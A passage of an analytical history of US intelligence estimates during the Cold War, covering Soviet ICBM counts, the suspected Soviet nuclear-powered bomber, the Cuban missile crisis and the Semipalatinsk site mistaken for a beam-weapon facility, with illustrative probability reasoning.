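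Kaplan suggested that the estimates also fell slowly because nearly everyone in American intelligence believed the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to strike first. A dozen missiles would be too few for that, so accepting such a low figure meant giving up the belief, and analysts who suspected a dozen preferred to say 40 or 50. The CIA history says more mildly that the estimators had meant to adjust their early forecasts gradually.

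The Air Force still disagreed in September, estimating about 50 launchers and arguing that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap. It also counted Moscow's aggressive foreign policy as evidence of a substantial force, which was the inference Khrushchev's bluff was designed to produce.

The Air Force's dissents were far too high, judged by the later count. Its June 1961 figure was at least 30 times the true one, and its forecasts for mid-1963 in the four estimates that covered that date were between nearly three and eight times too high. The main text of the estimates was also badly wrong. Day writes that CIA analysts argued for no more than a dozen missiles, but only a year before, the agency had forecast 150 for mid-1961. The Army and Navy came closest in both August 1960 and June 1961, but even they expected 100 to 200 launchers by mid-1963.

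Better analysis does not explain all of this. A high estimate helped the Air Force argue for more bombers and missiles of its own, and Parkinson and Potter say that the footnotes of 1960 served the short-term interests of each service, which would include the Army and Navy. The two low dissenters were also wrong about Plesetsk, which was a real SS-6 complex. In June 1961 they thought it unlikely that the Soviets had built an ICBM site there in the 1950s, and in September the Navy still thought the evidence pointed against one.

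## The Soviet nuclear-powered aircraft and the Caspian Sea Monster, 1957 to the late 1960s

While American agencies argued about Soviet missiles, they also had to judge whether the Soviet Union was building a nuclear-powered bomber. A nuclear jet engine uses heat from a reactor instead of burning fuel, so only the endurance of its crew and engines would limit how long the aircraft could fly. The main difficulty was shielding the crew from the reactor's radiation without making the aircraft too heavy to be useful. The agencies could count missile test flights, but they had almost no evidence about the nuclear aircraft. Even so, their estimates became alarming between 1957 and 1963 before the alarm faded.

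Garthoff (2016), who worked for the CIA in 1959, reconstructed this history from the declassified estimates. For the Soviet side he relied mostly on a 1993 article in the Russian army newspaper by Mikhail Rebrov, a retired colonel who had interviewed participants and read declassified records.

### The Swallow

Soviet designers studied nuclear bombers from 1952 and built a full-scale mock-up, but the work had low priority until 1955. That December, the US Air Force flew a B-36 bomber with a reactor aboard, only to test the shielding. The reactor did not power the aircraft. Soviet intelligence judged the flight a success and a step towards a nuclear bomber, and its assessment spurred on Soviet scientists.

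From 1956, Soviet engineers worked on a flying laboratory nicknamed the Swallow, in a hangar at a nuclear complex near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. It was a modified Tu-95, the largest Soviet bomber of the time. After several delays with the reactor, it flew in the summer of 1961. Like the American B-36, it carried a reactor that did not power its engines. The flights succeeded but showed that shielding the inside of the aircraft was too hard. Long-range missiles and ordinary bombers had also weakened the case for a nuclear-powered bomber, and the Soviet leadership cancelled the programme. Garthoff thinks American analysts probably learned the Swallow's purpose only long afterwards.

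### From "no positive evidence" to a possible test flight

An annual estimate on the Soviet Union first covered nuclear-powered aircraft in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. The text of NIE 11-4-57, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, states that the agencies had "no positive evidence" of Soviet research on nuclear aircraft, but judges that the Soviet programme was probably already developing and testing reactor parts. It also estimates that a suitable reactor could probably be ready in 1962, and that the Soviets might fly a partly nuclear-powered aircraft earlier for propaganda.

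Those two statements are compatible. Laboratory work on a reactor gives foreigners little to see, so a lack of evidence should barely have lowered the estimated likelihood of a programme. The Soviet Union had capable nuclear scientists and aircraft designers, and the United States was working on the same idea. The estimate was right that a programme existed, but it rested on general considerations, which gave little indication of how far the work had got.

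The estimates became more alarming in 1958 without any firm new evidence. In June, a Special NIE raised the possibility of an early Soviet test flight. In December, NIE 11-4-58 said the Soviets could fly a testbed within a few years, with a reactor providing useful thrust for part of the flight. The Navy and the Joint Staff thought this could happen during 1959. In both documents, the Air Force said a nuclear propulsion system "could now be undergoing flight tests".

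The December text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* for 1958 listed the bombers that the Soviets could soon bring into service and found that none would add much to their ability to strike America and return. It reasoned that Moscow might therefore skip to a more advanced aircraft, either a supersonic bomber burning high-energy chemical fuel or a nuclear-powered aircraft, and that one or both could probably be in service by mid-1963. American analysts were inferring a Soviet weapon from what they thought Soviet planners needed, as they did in the missile forecasts of the same period.

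The agencies did have one new piece of evidence. Western observers had seen a large new bomber at Moscow, which American intelligence named the Bounder. Analysts thought it had four turbojets and that, with ordinary fuel, its range would be marginal for an intercontinental attack. The estimate said that a nuclear design "cannot be excluded". But a short range also fit a disappointing conventional bomber, which is what the Bounder was. According to Garthoff, the Soviets never considered it as a nuclear testbed.

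### The Aviation Week story

Three weeks before the December estimate appeared, Aviation Week (1958), an American trade magazine, published an article titled "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". A news-agency summary of the article reprinted in New Zealand, Papers Past's *ATOM-POWERED BOMBER*, described the supposed aircraft as 195 feet long, with two nuclear engines of 70,000 pounds' thrust each and two conventional jets to help it take off. It had supposedly been flying near Moscow for at least two months and given the Soviets a four-year lead.

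The magazine's editor blamed American "penny pinching" and scientists led by James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser. Some defence officials told the news agency that the story seemed to contain some truth, though they wanted to study it further. The chairman of the Senate subcommittee on military spending promptly offered Eisenhower all the money he wanted for a nuclear aircraft.

Garthoff concludes that the magazine invented most of the story to win support for the American programme. The story did contain secret information about the Bounder, from a leak whose source is not publicly known. But the Bounder first flew on 27 October 1959, almost eleven months after the magazine reported test flights. The editor later argued that whether the aircraft had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", since the United States was falling behind anyway.

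The report's precise measurements made it look like an eyewitness account, but they could have described any large aircraft standing at an airfield. Only evidence of a reactor would have distinguished a nuclear-powered bomber from an ordinary one. On 10 December Eisenhower said there was "absolutely no intelligence" behind the report. The Air Force repeated its footnote thirteen days later. The two statements did not strictly conflict, because the Air Force had said only that test flights could be happening. In 1959 John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that any date for a Soviet nuclear flight was "purely a matter of conjecture".

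The lack of sightings was much better evidence against the magazine's claim than against a Soviet research programme. Suppose an analyst thought a hidden laboratory programme was 80% likely and gave American intelligence a 10% chance of noticing it. Finding nothing would lower the estimate only to 78%. If the same analyst thought it 20% likely that a nuclear bomber was flying around Moscow, with a 75% chance of detection, finding nothing would lower that estimate to about 6%. The figures are invented, but the chance of detecting the bomber should have been fairly high, because observers had spotted the Bounder around Moscow before it flew.

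Vasily Yemelyanov, head of the Soviet agency for the use of atomic energy, offered better evidence in November 1959, while touring American nuclear sites with Garthoff as his interpreter. He told reporters that the Soviet Union had not flown a nuclear aircraft and would have announced it proudly if it had. In private he told Garthoff that a programme existed, because "it would be foolish not to" have one, but that the military ran it and he did not know how far it had got. Both answers were true, as far as later evidence shows.

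### The Air Force dissents

In February 1960 the agencies wrote that they had identified no specific Soviet programme but believed one existed, and that they did not expect an operational nuclear-powered bomber by mid-1964. The Air Force dissented, saying that a few might be in service by then. It cited the aircraft's tactical and psychological advantages, the state of Soviet technology and evident Soviet interest. These were reasons why the Soviets might want such a bomber and might be able to build one, but they did not show that anyone was building one.

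The Air Force added similar footnotes to three more estimates that year, each time placing the possible bomber near the end of the period covered. As that period moved forward, the bomber's forecast date moved with it, and a new forecast replaced each one before its date arrived. No other agency joined these dissents.

The footnotes also depended on who held the office. Major General James Walsh wrote all of those from 1958 to 1960. His successor, Robert Breitweiser, wrote none between July 1961 and March 1963. In October 1963 a new chief, Jack Thomas, objected that the latest estimate did not mention a nuclear-powered bomber, and suggested that one might appear in about 1968. The agencies had gained no evidence in the meantime that would explain why the dissents stopped or why they resumed. Walsh and Thomas both had a reputation as hard-liners, so a reader in 1963 would have learned more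 from the list of previous dissents than from the new dissent.

### Estimates that followed the American programme

The main text of the estimates became more doubtful in 1961. In June it still said that the Soviets had been able to fly a nuclear testbed in 1960, though it also said there was no evidence they had built one. In August it said that the effort "may have encountered serious obstacles" and that a militarily useful aircraft was unlikely before the end of 1966. An October estimate said that even a working engine by 1963 or 1964 would require the programme to have had steady progress and strong support since 1956, and it called both uncertain. The estimates did not mention the subject again until July 1963, when one on Soviet atomic energy said that the programme seemed to have been delayed and "may have been cut back or even canceled".

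Garthoff finds that these changes match doubts about the American nuclear aircraft more closely than they match the little that was known about the Soviet one.

| Year | American estimates | American programme | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | No positive evidence, but development probable | Reactor-carrying B-36 flights end | Work on the Swallow under way |
| 1958 | Testbed possible within a few years | Supporters block a decision to cancel | Work continues |
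| 1959–60 | Programme likely, no operational bomber expected | Eisenhower makes sharp cuts | Work continues |
| 1961 | Serious obstacles suspected from August | Kennedy cancels it on 28 March | Swallow flies in summer, then leaders cancel |
| 1963 | Perhaps cut back or cancelled | Already cancelled | Already cancelled |

The best evidence for his view comes from the summer of 1961, when the agencies first suggested that the Soviet programme was in serious trouble. The programme had just reached its most advanced stage, flying a reactor, but Kennedy had cancelled the American programme five months earlier. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission also had a motive for the earlier alarm, because they sponsored the main American project. Their members on the interagency committee for atomic intelligence were the most consistent alarmists about the Soviet one. Garthoff says that until the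 cancellation there was reluctance to weaken the argument that the United States was in a race.

However, this correlation rests on only a few dates, and Garthoff quotes no document in which a drafter changed a judgment to protect the American project. The August estimate also cited evidence about the Soviet Union, including the generally low level of its reactor technology and the declining number of Soviet statements about progress. Soviet publications on the subject had indeed almost stopped after 1959. The Air Force dissent of 1963 came after the main American programme had ended, so a wish to protect a budget cannot easily explain that dissent.

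American experience was also legitimate evidence. By 1961 the United States had spent about $7 billion learning how hard it was to build a nuclear aircraft, and Soviet engineers faced the same problem of stopping radiation. Analysts therefore had good reason to doubt that the Soviets would produce a useful bomber, but they could not tell from the American decision whether Soviet leaders had reached the same conclusion. The estimates were roughly right because both governments faced the same physics, could build long-range missiles instead and gave up in the same year. If the Soviets had carried on alone, analysts using the American programme as a guide would probably have missed it.

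### A proposal to invent the bomber

In November 1961, after both countries had given up, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the head of military intelligence, Pyotr Ivashutin, proposed a deception to the Communist Party's Central Committee. They wanted to spread a "legend" that the Soviet Union had flown an aircraft with a nuclear engine and had used the Bounder as the basis for a strategic bomber of unlimited range. The proposal came to light when Soviet archives opened in the early 1990s.

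Garthoff suggests that the Aviation Week affair and the Bounder's appearance at a Soviet air show in July 1961 may have given the two men the idea. The Americans had already partly invented the story. Encouraging them to waste money on a nuclear aircraft would also have been safe, because the Soviets now believed such an aircraft was impractical.

Nobody has established whether the Central Committee approved the plan, and Garthoff found no sign that anyone carried it out. The Bounder had made its last flight that July, so the Soviets would have had trouble backing the story with an aircraft. No evidence connects the plan to the 1963 Air Force footnote. The deception might have produced that sort of judgment, but the Air Force had written much the same thing before the plan was proposed.

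### Two monsters on the Caspian

Between 1958 and 1961, American intelligence also noticed a strange aircraft beside a dock on the Caspian Sea. CIA analysts identified it as a rebuilt Tu-95 with four turbojets and pontoons. They called it the Caspian Sea Monster and never saw it fly.

Some analysts suspected that it was meant for testing radiation shielding, as the B-36 had been. They had grounds for this, because the Soviets would need such tests and the US Navy had considered fitting nuclear engines to the Princess, a large British seaplane. In 1960 analysts also received a translated Soviet book that described a 1950 proposal for a giant seaplane with four nuclear engines. Others doubted the connection, but nobody offered another explanation for the craft, so the nuclear one remained. By coincidence, the real Soviet testbed was also a modified Tu-95, but it was in Kazakhstan.

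In Heuer's terms, the list of hypotheses did not include the true one. Adding "something we have not thought of" to the list would at least have kept the suspicion from growing stronger merely because there was no competing explanation.

The missing explanation came from a second, much larger craft, which Garthoff says American intelligence identified on the Caspian in 1966. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *LARGE AERO (OR HYDRO) DYNAMICALLY SHAPED OBJECT KASPIYSK, USSR* (1967) describes a 320-foot object resting on barges, similar to a large aircraft without wings or engines. According to Paterson's *Riding the Caspian Sea Monster*, analysts first guessed that it was an unfinished aeroplane, possibly a seaplane. They then calculated that it would fly badly even when finished, and noticed that its engines sat far forward of the wing. The craft was a surface-effect vehicle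 with ordinary turbojet engines, which skims just above the water on a cushion of air between its wings and the surface.

CIA analysts then re-examined the first craft and concluded that it had been a failed attempt at a similar vehicle and had played no part in the nuclear programme.

Popular accounts generally mention only the second craft, and they disagree about how analysts found and understood it. MuckRock's *The CIA's hunt for the Caspian Sea Monster* credits a U-2 flight in 1967, but the photo-interpreters' note from that June refers to a mission labelled "KH", the designation for American photographic satellites. Wikipedia's *Caspian Sea Monster* traces the name to the letters "KM" on the hull and says that the Americans recognised what type of vehicle it was only in the 1980s. Garthoff says instead that the CIA named the earlier craft for its location and odd appearance, then reused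 the name.

Smith supports Garthoff on the date of recognition, writing in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that by the late 1960s analysts had concluded that the Soviets were studying two classes of surface-effect vehicle. But he does not mention a craft seen between 1958 and 1961 or a suspected nuclear role, so that part of the story depends on Garthoff's account. Garthoff cites no Soviet record of what the first craft was for. The CIA's second explanation of it was much more plausible than the first, but was still inferred from a resemblance.

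## Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union still had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but it had many medium-range missiles that could hit American cities from somewhere much closer. In July 1962 Soviet ships began carrying weapons and soldiers to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before. On 19 September American intelligence agencies judged, without dissent, that the Soviets were unlikely to put nuclear missiles on the island, but the first missiles had probably arrived during the previous two weeks.

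### The argument of the September estimate

The estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962), began with the Soviet motive. The agencies wrote that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for its political advantages and was arming Castro to deter an American attempt to overthrow him. The weapons analysts had identified so far, including anti-aircraft missiles, coastal-defence missiles, fighters and torpedo boats, suited that purpose.

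The agencies then considered whether the Soviets would go further and build an offensive base in Cuba. They accepted that medium-range missiles there would give the Soviets "considerable military advantage". But they believed Soviet leaders understood that such a base might provoke the American intervention that Moscow wanted to prevent.

The agencies also reasoned from past Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union had not placed such missiles even in its East European satellites, and putting them in Cuba would mean taking far more risk than it had before. The agencies thought a submarine base was more likely than a missile base, but that both were incompatible with Soviet policy as they understood it. They thought, however, that Moscow might be tempted to send weapons it could call defensive, such as light bombers and short-range missiles.

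Past Soviet behaviour deserved some weight as a base rate, but analysts had to choose which cases to count. Lehman's (1962) review for the CIA's director, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, pointed to Indonesia. In August 1962, during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea, Moscow had sped up its arms deliveries and let Soviet crews take six submarines on war patrols. It had therefore just risked a clash with an American ally for a smaller gain than Cuba offered. The premise about the satellites was also false. Records that emerged after the Cold War show that the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959.

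When the agencies weighed the risk to the Soviets of installing missiles, they also failed to ask how much smaller it would be if the Soviets could finish in secret. The danger of American intervention was greatest before the missiles were ready to fire, because after that an attack on them could start a nuclear war. Michael Douglas Smith (2007) writes in *The Perils of Analysis* that Khrushchev expected operational missiles to stop the United States from acting.

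Some evidence available on 19 September also pointed to something unusual. Lehman faulted the estimators for giving too little weight to the speed of the deliveries and the high probability that Soviet soldiers were manning the new sites. They were still comparing Cuba with slower aid programmes, in which local crews trained before they received their weapons.

### McCone's inference

John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, disagreed. He had raised the possibility of medium-range missiles on 10 August, before anyone had photographed an anti-aircraft missile site in Cuba. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) reports that McCone argued the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles, knew it, and would probably try to catch up. He also pointed out that Moscow could cite American missiles in Italy and Turkey as a justification.

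On 29 August a U-2 photographed sites in western Cuba for the SA-2, the type of missile that had shot down Gary Powers. McCone was on his honeymoon on the French Riviera and sent his views by cable, in correspondence that CIA (2004) released. On 10 September he wrote that such costly security was hard to reconcile with Cuba's policy of letting refugees leave and allowing legal travel. He thought the defences might be there to hide "some offensive capability", such as medium-range missiles, which the Soviets would install once American aircraft could no longer fly over the island. Ten days later he objected to the estimate, arguing that a missile base would give the Soviets something valuable to trade in other disputes, so they might take unexpected risks to get one.

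The CIA's Board of National Estimates had replied to the first argument on 11 September. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, it still thought there were more reasonable explanations for the SA-2s than hiding ballistic missiles. The Soviets had supplied the same weapon to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq without sending nuclear missiles afterwards. Cuba also had more reason than those countries to fear an attack, since the CIA was running a covert programme, Operation Mongoose, to overthrow its government.

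The Board was right that SA-2s alone were weak evidence. Suppose an analyst saw a 10% chance that the Soviets planned to install nuclear missiles, and thought they would send SA-2s 95% of the time if they did and 60% of the time if they did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so finding SA-2s would raise the estimate only to 15%.

The scale of the defences was better evidence for McCone's view. The CIA expected about 25 SA-2 sites in Cuba, whereas Indonesia, a far larger country, had contracted for 14. If only a quarter of purely defensive programmes would be that large, the ratio rises to 3.8 and the estimated chance of nuclear missiles to about 30%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that McCone could have reasoned well even if missiles remained less likely than not. A 30% chance would have justified frequent flights over the island, which he had urged on 7 September.

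### Reports that needed a photograph

Refugees and agents had been wrongly reporting missiles in Cuba for years, so analysts reasonably distrusted new reports. The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, and Lehman found that every one was false or a misreading of something else. Several hundred reports of Soviet weapons, including ICBMs, dated from before August 1960, when the Soviet Union had not yet sent Cuba any arms.

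The National Photographic Interpretation Center checked ground reports against aerial photographs, examining 138 reports between May and early October 1962. Only three described missile activity that interpreters could not link to the anti-aircraft or coastal missiles, and the photographs contradicted all three. From about 14 August, CIA officers who wrote daily intelligence had orders not to publish reports of missile bases until the centre had checked them.

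This filter depended on recent photographs, but from 5 September there were none of western Cuba. Officials had become nervous about the U-2 after one strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August and another was lost over China about ten days later. On 10 September the CIA asked for two long flights over the parts of Cuba that recent missions had missed. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, feared that a shootdown would provoke condemnation abroad and demands at home for an invasion. At his insistence, the planners replaced the long flights with two outside Cuban airspace and two quick crossings of other parts of the island, all avoiding known SA-2 sites. Those sites surrounded the places where the Soviets were about to install the missiles.

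Bad weather then prevented flights on 20 of the programme's 26 days. Holland counts 45 days in which no aircraft photographed the San Cristóbal area, west of Havana. The pictures of 29 August had correctly shown no missiles there, since none had arrived, but they were soon out of date. According to Lehman, a camera could not have caught missile equipment there before 17 September.

Few if any of the CIA analysts working on Cuba had clearance to know about U-2 operations. They kept asking for photographic confirmation without knowing that the September flights would avoid the area. The probability that those flights would detect missiles there was zero, so the lack of confirmation was not evidence that the missiles were absent.

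Reporting also faced a political restriction. Lehman describes a ban on publishing anything about offensive weapons without the approval of the agency heads, but in a covering note he mentions his attempt "to write around the President's role". According to Holland, Kennedy had told the acting director, Marshall Carter, on 1 September to keep the news of the SA-2s secret, and Carter passed the restriction on as if it were his own. Lehman estimated that without the ban the President might have heard of suspicious activity near San Cristóbal slightly more than a week sooner.

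### How two convoy reports led to the flight

On 12 September an observer in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas. Under interrogation he said they resembled the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile. The CIA circulated his report on 21 September. Six days later it received a second report that matched the first in many details and described a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September. Analysts thought the two people might have seen the same convoy. An agent had also sent a message in secret writing about "very secret and important work" in the mountains near San Cristóbal.

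Between 1 and 3 October, analysts drew up a request to photograph an area bounded by four towns and search it for SS-4s. Holland reports that the CIA officers handling the Mongoose reports persuaded a colonel in the Defense Intelligence Agency to put the request forward, because they feared the White House would discount anything that came from the CIA alone.

McCone, now back in Washington, complained to senior officials on 4 October that nobody had photographed the western end of the island for a month. On 9 October they agreed to one flight over it. McCone later denied that suspected missiles were the reason for the route, but Lehman's account is more convincing on this point because it quotes the recommendation put to the meeting, for a U-2 flight "over the suspect MRBM site". The reports determined where the aircraft went, but McCone's campaign against the restrictions probably helped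 get the flight approved.

### Identifying the missiles

On 14 October Major Richard Heyser took 928 pictures of the area in six minutes. By the next afternoon interpreters had found canvas-covered missiles on trailers and measured them at about 67 feet long, roughly twice the length of an SA-2. On 16 October briefers told Kennedy that this left two candidates. The SS-3 was about 68 feet long. The SS-4, which had a longer range, was about 73 feet long with its nose cone, but the Soviets might have removed it.

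Analysts could also draw on secret Soviet documents from Oleg Penkovsky, whose material carried the codeword IRONBARK. The codeword appears on the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, and a volume of CIA documents held by the National Security Archive confirms that the agency used his material in its missile evaluations. Photographs can show a missile's length and the layout of its launch site, while technical documents help analysts recognise the surrounding equipment and judge how long a crew would need to ready the missile.

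The first observer's description, the photographs and Penkovsky's documents came from unconnected sources, so their agreement was strong evidence. When interpreters found two more launch sites north of Santa Clara, they could tell from earlier photographs, taken on 5 September, that neither site had existed then.

### Warheads and troops

The photographs proved that the missiles were there, but they did not show whether the nuclear warheads had arrived or how many Soviet soldiers were on the island.

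| | American estimates | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel | about 4,200 (18 September); 8,000–10,000 (late October); 22,000 (revised after the crisis) | about 42,000 |
| Nuclear warheads | presence unconfirmed in October | 162, about 90 of them tactical |

The warhead figures come from Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, which cites Garthoff and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary. The troop figure comes from Soviet accounts published after the Cold War.

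In late October the Navy reported that Khrushchev had told an American businessman, William Knox, that nuclear warheads were already in Cuba. The State Department heard that Knox had nothing particularly new to say. CIA analysts said they had "no positive evidence" of warheads, although they had seen what looked like warhead storage buildings near several launch sites. A warhead in a building or a closed van cannot be seen from the air, so the lack of sightings should have lowered the estimated probability of warheads in Cuba very little. The launch sites were better evidence, because the Soviets had little reason to risk deploying missiles without warheads.

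The tactical warheads were for short-range weapons, which Soviet troops could have used against an American landing. Kennedy's advisers were considering an invasion at the time. An invasion force that planned for 10,000 Soviet soldiers would have met about 40,000, armed with nuclear weapons.

Analysts seem to have undercounted the troops partly because they relied on sightings of passenger ships. In September the CIA raised its estimate after spotting two more on the way to Cuba, but many of the troops had crossed below deck in cargo ships. The Soviets had also misled some of their own units about the destination. According to Heitchue (2022), they named the operation after Anadyr, a town in north-eastern Siberia, and issued some units with winter clothing.

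### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, who had chaired the Board of National Estimates, admitted that the board had "come down on the wrong side" of the question, but did not think its method was at fault. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) argued that nobody had direct evidence of the missiles when the agencies approved the estimate on 19 September. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight relevant reports from more than a thousand. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, but those arrived after 19 September.

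Without direct evidence, the Board had relied on what it knew of Soviet caution. Kent rejected always warning of the worst case, because officials would either stop listening or be frightened into a bad policy. He also thought the early October reports would have justified softening the estimate's wording but not changing its conclusion. He argued that the Board had correctly judged how the United States would react, but that Khrushchev had not, and that no method could reliably predict such a mistake.

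Kent was right that one bad outcome does not show that a probability was unreasonable, since things that analysts call unlikely should sometimes happen. His account of the evidence is also hard to fault on the reports of missiles, but it does not answer Lehman's complaint about the pace of the build-up and the Soviet crews.

Smith mainly objects that the estimators never examined their assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. They imagined a Soviet leader who reasoned like a Western official and knew American opinion as well as they did. If they had stated the assumption, readers could have seen how much depended on it. Smith also notes that policymakers now ask to hear about unlikely outcomes that would have serious consequences, although Kent had thought such information was of little use to them.

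Khrushchev's decision was also less plainly a mistake than Kent supposed. Holland argues that if the flight had come a week or ten days later, analysts would have judged some of the missiles ready to fire when they found them, and Kennedy might have had to settle on worse terms. As it was, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The second promise stayed secret for nearly three decades, so Kent's readers in 1964 could not take it into account. The Soviet plan was a gamble that failed partly because of when the Americans looked, and an estimator could have considered it possible without thinking Khrushchev irrational.

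Holland thinks the argument over the estimate has drawn attention away from a more serious failure, the decision to stop photographing western Cuba. I would not separate the two so sharply, because both reflected the same belief that missiles were improbable. However, the main decision to restrict flights came nine days before the estimate, and Lehman found no sign that anyone cited the estimate against further flights.

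### Good reasoning or luck?

McCone was right that the Soviets were putting missiles in Cuba and that the SA-2s were there to protect them, but he was wrong to think the SA-2s were meant to keep them secret. According to General Anatoly Gribkov, whom Holland cites, the Soviets sent the SA-2s to protect the missiles from air attack. Soviet commanders could not switch on the integrated air-defence system until late October, and Heitchue adds that the Soviets made no attempt to hide the missile sites from overhead photography.

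He also expected the ballistic missiles to arrive after the SA-2 network was complete, but they came before. Lehman found that other senior officials, too, always discussed ballistic missiles as something that would follow a working air defence. This assumption made the search seem less urgent in September, when the missiles were arriving.

The estimate was probably closer than McCone to the truth about Khrushchev's motive. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that Khrushchev was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion, and that the missiles' strategic value seems to have been a secondary reason for sending them. The agencies had understood that he wanted to protect Cuba but underestimated how far he would go to do it.

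Smith quotes a study in a volume edited by James Blight and David Welch that found "no interesting general lesson" in McCone's judgment. That seems too harsh, because McCone asked what the defences were for, noticed that they were unusually expensive, and pressed for the flights that could prove him right or wrong. But he had suspected missiles before anyone found the SA-2 sites, so the sites cannot have been the origin of his belief, and the belief may have influenced how he interpreted them.

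One correct warning cannot show whether McCone reasoned well. Suppose a careful analyst warns in 80% of cases where missiles are coming and 10% of cases where they are not, while an alarmist always warns. When missiles are coming, the alarmist is slightly more likely to give a correct warning. The two differ mainly when there are no missiles, so it would be more useful to know what McCone said about other Soviet arms shipments, especially the SA-2s that went to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq. His caution in 1959 about the supposed Soviet nuclear-powered bomber is weak evidence that he was not an alarmist.

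## The Soviet test site taken for a beam weapon, 1975 to 1992

American interpreters identified the missiles in Cuba within about a day of the flight that photographed them because they already knew what Soviet medium-range missiles looked like. In the 1970s, satellites photographed a research site near Semipalatinsk, in the region of Kazakhstan where Soviet engineers had worked on their nuclear test aircraft. The pictures were detailed, but analysts could not agree on what the site was for. The CIA called it URDF-3 (Unidentified Research and Development Facility 3), and Air Force intelligence called it PNUTS (Possible Nuclear Underground Test Site).

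Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, believed the Soviets were developing a particle-beam weapon there. Such a weapon would accelerate atomic particles to nearly the speed of light and fire them at incoming nuclear warheads. If it worked, the Soviet Union could attack the United States without fearing American missiles. Keegan took his evidence to the CIA's director, William Colby, in 1975, but failed to persuade the agency. He retired in January 1977 and went public. That May, Aviation Week presented his case in a long article by its military editor, Robinson (1977), *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*. The same magazine had reported a Soviet nuclear bomber in 1958.

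In September 1992, visitors toured the site and learned that it was Baikal-1, a test facility for nuclear rocket engines. In *The Death-Beam Gap*, the defence analyst Pike (1992) used a report of that visit to re-examine Keegan's evidence.

A nuclear rocket heats hydrogen in a reactor instead of burning it, and the hot gas rushes out of a nozzle and pushes the rocket forward. Hydrogen works well because it has the lightest molecules of any gas, and at a given temperature exhaust speed is inversely proportional to the square root of molecular weight. An ordinary engine burning hydrogen and oxygen expels mainly steam, whose molecules are nine times as heavy as hydrogen's, so at the same temperature a nuclear rocket's exhaust would be three times as fast, as CIA's *The Soviet Space Nuclear Power Program* (1991) explains. Testing such an engine requires a reactor, a large store of liquid hydrogen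 and somewhere to release the hot gas.

### Five signs and two readings

Keegan's supporters thought nuclear explosions or powerful generators inside buried steel spheres at the site would produce bursts of energy. Cables would carry the energy to a large building, where an accelerator would use it to create a beam of protons. Magnets would bend the beam into an underground vacuum tube, about a kilometre long, that would imitate conditions in space.

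The large building was the reactor test building. It was 700 feet long and 200 feet wide, with reinforced concrete walls 10 feet thick, and some American officials believed it held the accelerator and its power stores. Pike reports that the building was so large because it had to service three test reactors at once. He does not explain the thick walls, but concrete is a common shield against a reactor's radiation.

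The spheres seemed to be stronger evidence. Satellite images had shown workers digging four holes through solid granite and, in a nearby building, making curved steel segments shaped like pieces of orange peel. Analysts calculated that the segments would form two spheres about 18 metres across. According to Robinson, some American physicists objected at first that nobody could weld such thick steel strongly enough to contain a nuclear explosion. American officials later learned that Soviet factories had for years made pressure vessels using a method called flux welding, so such strong welds seemed possible after all.

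The visit showed that there were three spheres and that they were tanks for liquid hydrogen. Builders had filled the gap between each tank and the surrounding rock with concrete, which supported the metal, so it could be fairly thin. The two sides had argued over how the Soviets could weld a thick steel vessel, but the design did not require one.

Satellites also photographed railway tank cars loaded with liquid hydrogen. Air Force analysts thought the Soviets used it for cryogenic pumping, which creates a vacuum by freezing leftover gas onto very cold surfaces. Some American scientists objected that liquid hydrogen was too dangerous for this, but Soviet researchers had published papers on using it this way. The cars were actually bringing hydrogen for the underground tanks.

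Five rings of sensors, spaced about 5 kilometres apart, surrounded the main building, with a sensor at every 5 degrees of arc. Analysts first thought the sensors tracked clouds of hydrogen, but the layout was so exact that some decided the Soviets were using them to track the beam or measure where it struck. The sensors monitored radiation released by the open-air engine tests, so the first interpretation was nearly right.

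Simple geometry should have counted against the second reading. On a ring 5 kilometres from the building, sensors 5 degrees apart are more than 400 metres from each other, so a narrow beam would usually pass between them, but a large drifting cloud would not. Under the beam theory, the test beam would also have stayed inside a buried tube about a kilometre long, where most of these sensors could not have measured it.

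The last sign was burning hydrogen. Robinson reported that American early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches by their heat, had helped to identify seven possible beam tests since November 1975. American officials also spoke of large hydrogen flames and of hydrogen in the upper atmosphere with traces of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Keegan and his advisers had predicted that the Soviets would have to vent hydrogen and that the satellites could detect it, so these reports must have made their theory more convincing. But a nuclear rocket engine releases hot hydrogen whenever it runs, and visitors in 1992 traced the flames to engine tests.

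Pike left two questions open about this last sign. The number of tests that American intelligence reportedly observed around 1976 did not seem to fit the dates the Soviets gave, and he could not see how the satellites would have identified tritium. The CIA's 1991 paper dates the first nearly full-scale tests of Soviet nuclear rocket fuel to 1975, which fits the satellite detections better. But the agency may have taken that date from the same detections, so it does not settle the first question.

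Some of the signs also depended on each other. Any site that uses liquid hydrogen in bulk needs vehicles to deliver it, tanks to store it and a way to dispose of the gas. The tank cars, spheres and flames therefore amounted to little more than one piece of evidence once analysts knew about the hydrogen.

### The sceptics

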